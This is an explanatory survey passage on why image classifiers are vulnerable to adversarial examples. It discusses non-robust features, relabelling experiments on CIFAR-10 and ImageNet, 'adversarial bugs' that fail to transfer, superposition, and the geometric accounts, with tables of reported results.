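Yang and colleagues object that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification, because the classes in real datasets are well separated, whereas those in the model overlap. Results on CIFAR-10 favour this objection: the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison is only about one percentage point less accurate on unaltered images than the standard network discussed earlier, although a standard network trained on the same additional data might do better. Tsipras and colleagues allow that a perfect classifier may exist, but point out that training may still produce one that relies on fragile signals.

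### Learning from images with the wrong labels

If fragile signals predict the label, a network should be able to learn from them alone. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker lowers $y f(x)$ as far as the budget allows. A non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robustly useful.

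In one experiment, researchers chose a target class for each training image. They changed the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class, then relabeled it as that class. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat", though it still looked like a dog. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
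|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog has the same wrong label, so a network that learned what dogs look like would give that label to every dog in the test set and score close to zero. Fixed targets make a cleaner test than random ones, because with random targets some information about the visible object can leak into the labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

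The result also helps explain why attacks transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

In another experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. They adjusted the pixels of unrelated images until each one's internal representation in an adversarially trained network matched that of a training image. Ordinary training on the resulting images gave a network with limited robustness. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, its robust accuracy was 42.2% for changes of size 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% at 8/255 for the adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features.

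The nature of these non-robust features is also unclear. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features are small but predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of a dataset.

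### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran replied to Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 with adversarial examples that contain no useful feature. The attack changes an image so that one network assigns it to the target class while several other networks, trained in the same way, still assign it to the original class. When Crawford and colleagues relabelled images of this kind and trained on them, test accuracy was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, about the same as guessing. They call these images adversarial bugs.

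Bugs are also less stable than ordinary adversarial examples. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples were still classified as their target label, compared with 4% of bugs. Another 86% of bugs were classified correctly again.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable. It therefore matters how common bugs are. Crawford and colleagues measured how far each successful attack on a CIFAR-10 network moved the average output of four other networks of the same design. They divided this shift by the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes. The table shows the share of attacks for which this ratio was below 0.1.

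| ℓ∞ budget | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly every attack on the standard network also changed the other networks' outputs, but at 1/255 most attacks did not. An attack with a large budget goes well past the nearest error, so the errors closest to an image may often be bugs even though typical attacks at 8/255 use shared features. All five networks have the same design and training data, so a blind spot caused by the design would wrongly count as a feature of the data under this measure.

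Bugs and features respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. At 1/255, it reduced the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average ℓ2 change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

### Features that share directions

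Work from 2025 and 2026 attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

A rough calculation shows how an attacker could use this. Suppose a layer with 512 dimensions represents 2,000 features as random directions, and the network detects "cat" by measuring the layer's activity along the cat direction. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.044, positive or negative. If every other feature changes by 0.02 with a random sign, the cat reading changes by about 0.04, but an attacker who can choose the signs can change it by about 1.4, which is more than the reading of 1 that a full-strength cat feature produces. The fast gradient sign method uses the same arithmetic on pixels instead of features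 inside the network.

Superposition could produce both adversarial examples that transfer between networks and ones that don't. If the random starting weights determine which features overlap, the overlaps will differ between two networks, and an attack on one needn't fool the other. If the overlap depends on correlations in the data instead, attacks will transfer. Transfer alone therefore can't confirm or refute superposition as the explanation. A better test would vary how much the features overlap while keeping the data and accuracy the same, and check whether robustness changes.

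### How the proposals fit the geometry

All of these proposals rely on high-dimensional arithmetic. In the Gaussian model, the model of Tsipras and colleagues, and superposition, the effects of a chosen change add up over many coordinates, while those of a random change mostly cancel. None of the proposals requires that concentration of measure put errors near every image, and they apply even if photographs fill almost none of the cube.

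Ilyas and colleagues connect features to geometry using two Gaussian classes. Suppose the class averages are 1 and −1 along one direction, where the standard deviation is 0.5, and 0.05 and −0.05 along another, where it is 0.02. A classifier using only the first direction is 97.7% accurate, and its boundary is at distance 1 from the class averages. The most accurate classifier uses both directions and reaches 99.9%, but its boundary is only 0.08 from the averages, because it gives about 30 times as much weight to the second direction, in which the data hardly vary. Photographs have a great many directions like the second. The thinness of the data in these directions, which stops the concentration theorems from applying to images, may therefore also make non-robust features possible.

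The proposals differ most in what should happen with unlimited data:

| Explanation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples (Gaussian model) | robust | robust |
| Too much computation (hidden directions) | fragile | fragile |
| Non-robust features (weak coordinates) | fragile | robust, but less accurate |

So far, image networks look most like the last row. Salvatore and colleagues note that CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial examples despite training on massive datasets, so more data alone doesn't seem to make an ordinary network robust. But adversarial training helps, and helps more with more data, so a shortage of examples probably matters once training aims at robustness.

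Non-robust features can't be the whole explanation, because networks with random weights are fragile before they have learned anything from data. The geometric accounts are incomplete too. Even if a network's "cat" region passes close to every photograph, that doesn't explain why photographs moved into the region taught another network to recognise real cats in the relabelling experiment. One way to compare the two accounts would be to take the images of static that one network confidently labels "cat" and show them to a second, separately trained network. If the second network also tends to label them "cat", the static contains features that both networks learned from the data. If its labels are unrelated, the "cat" region is peculiar to the first network.
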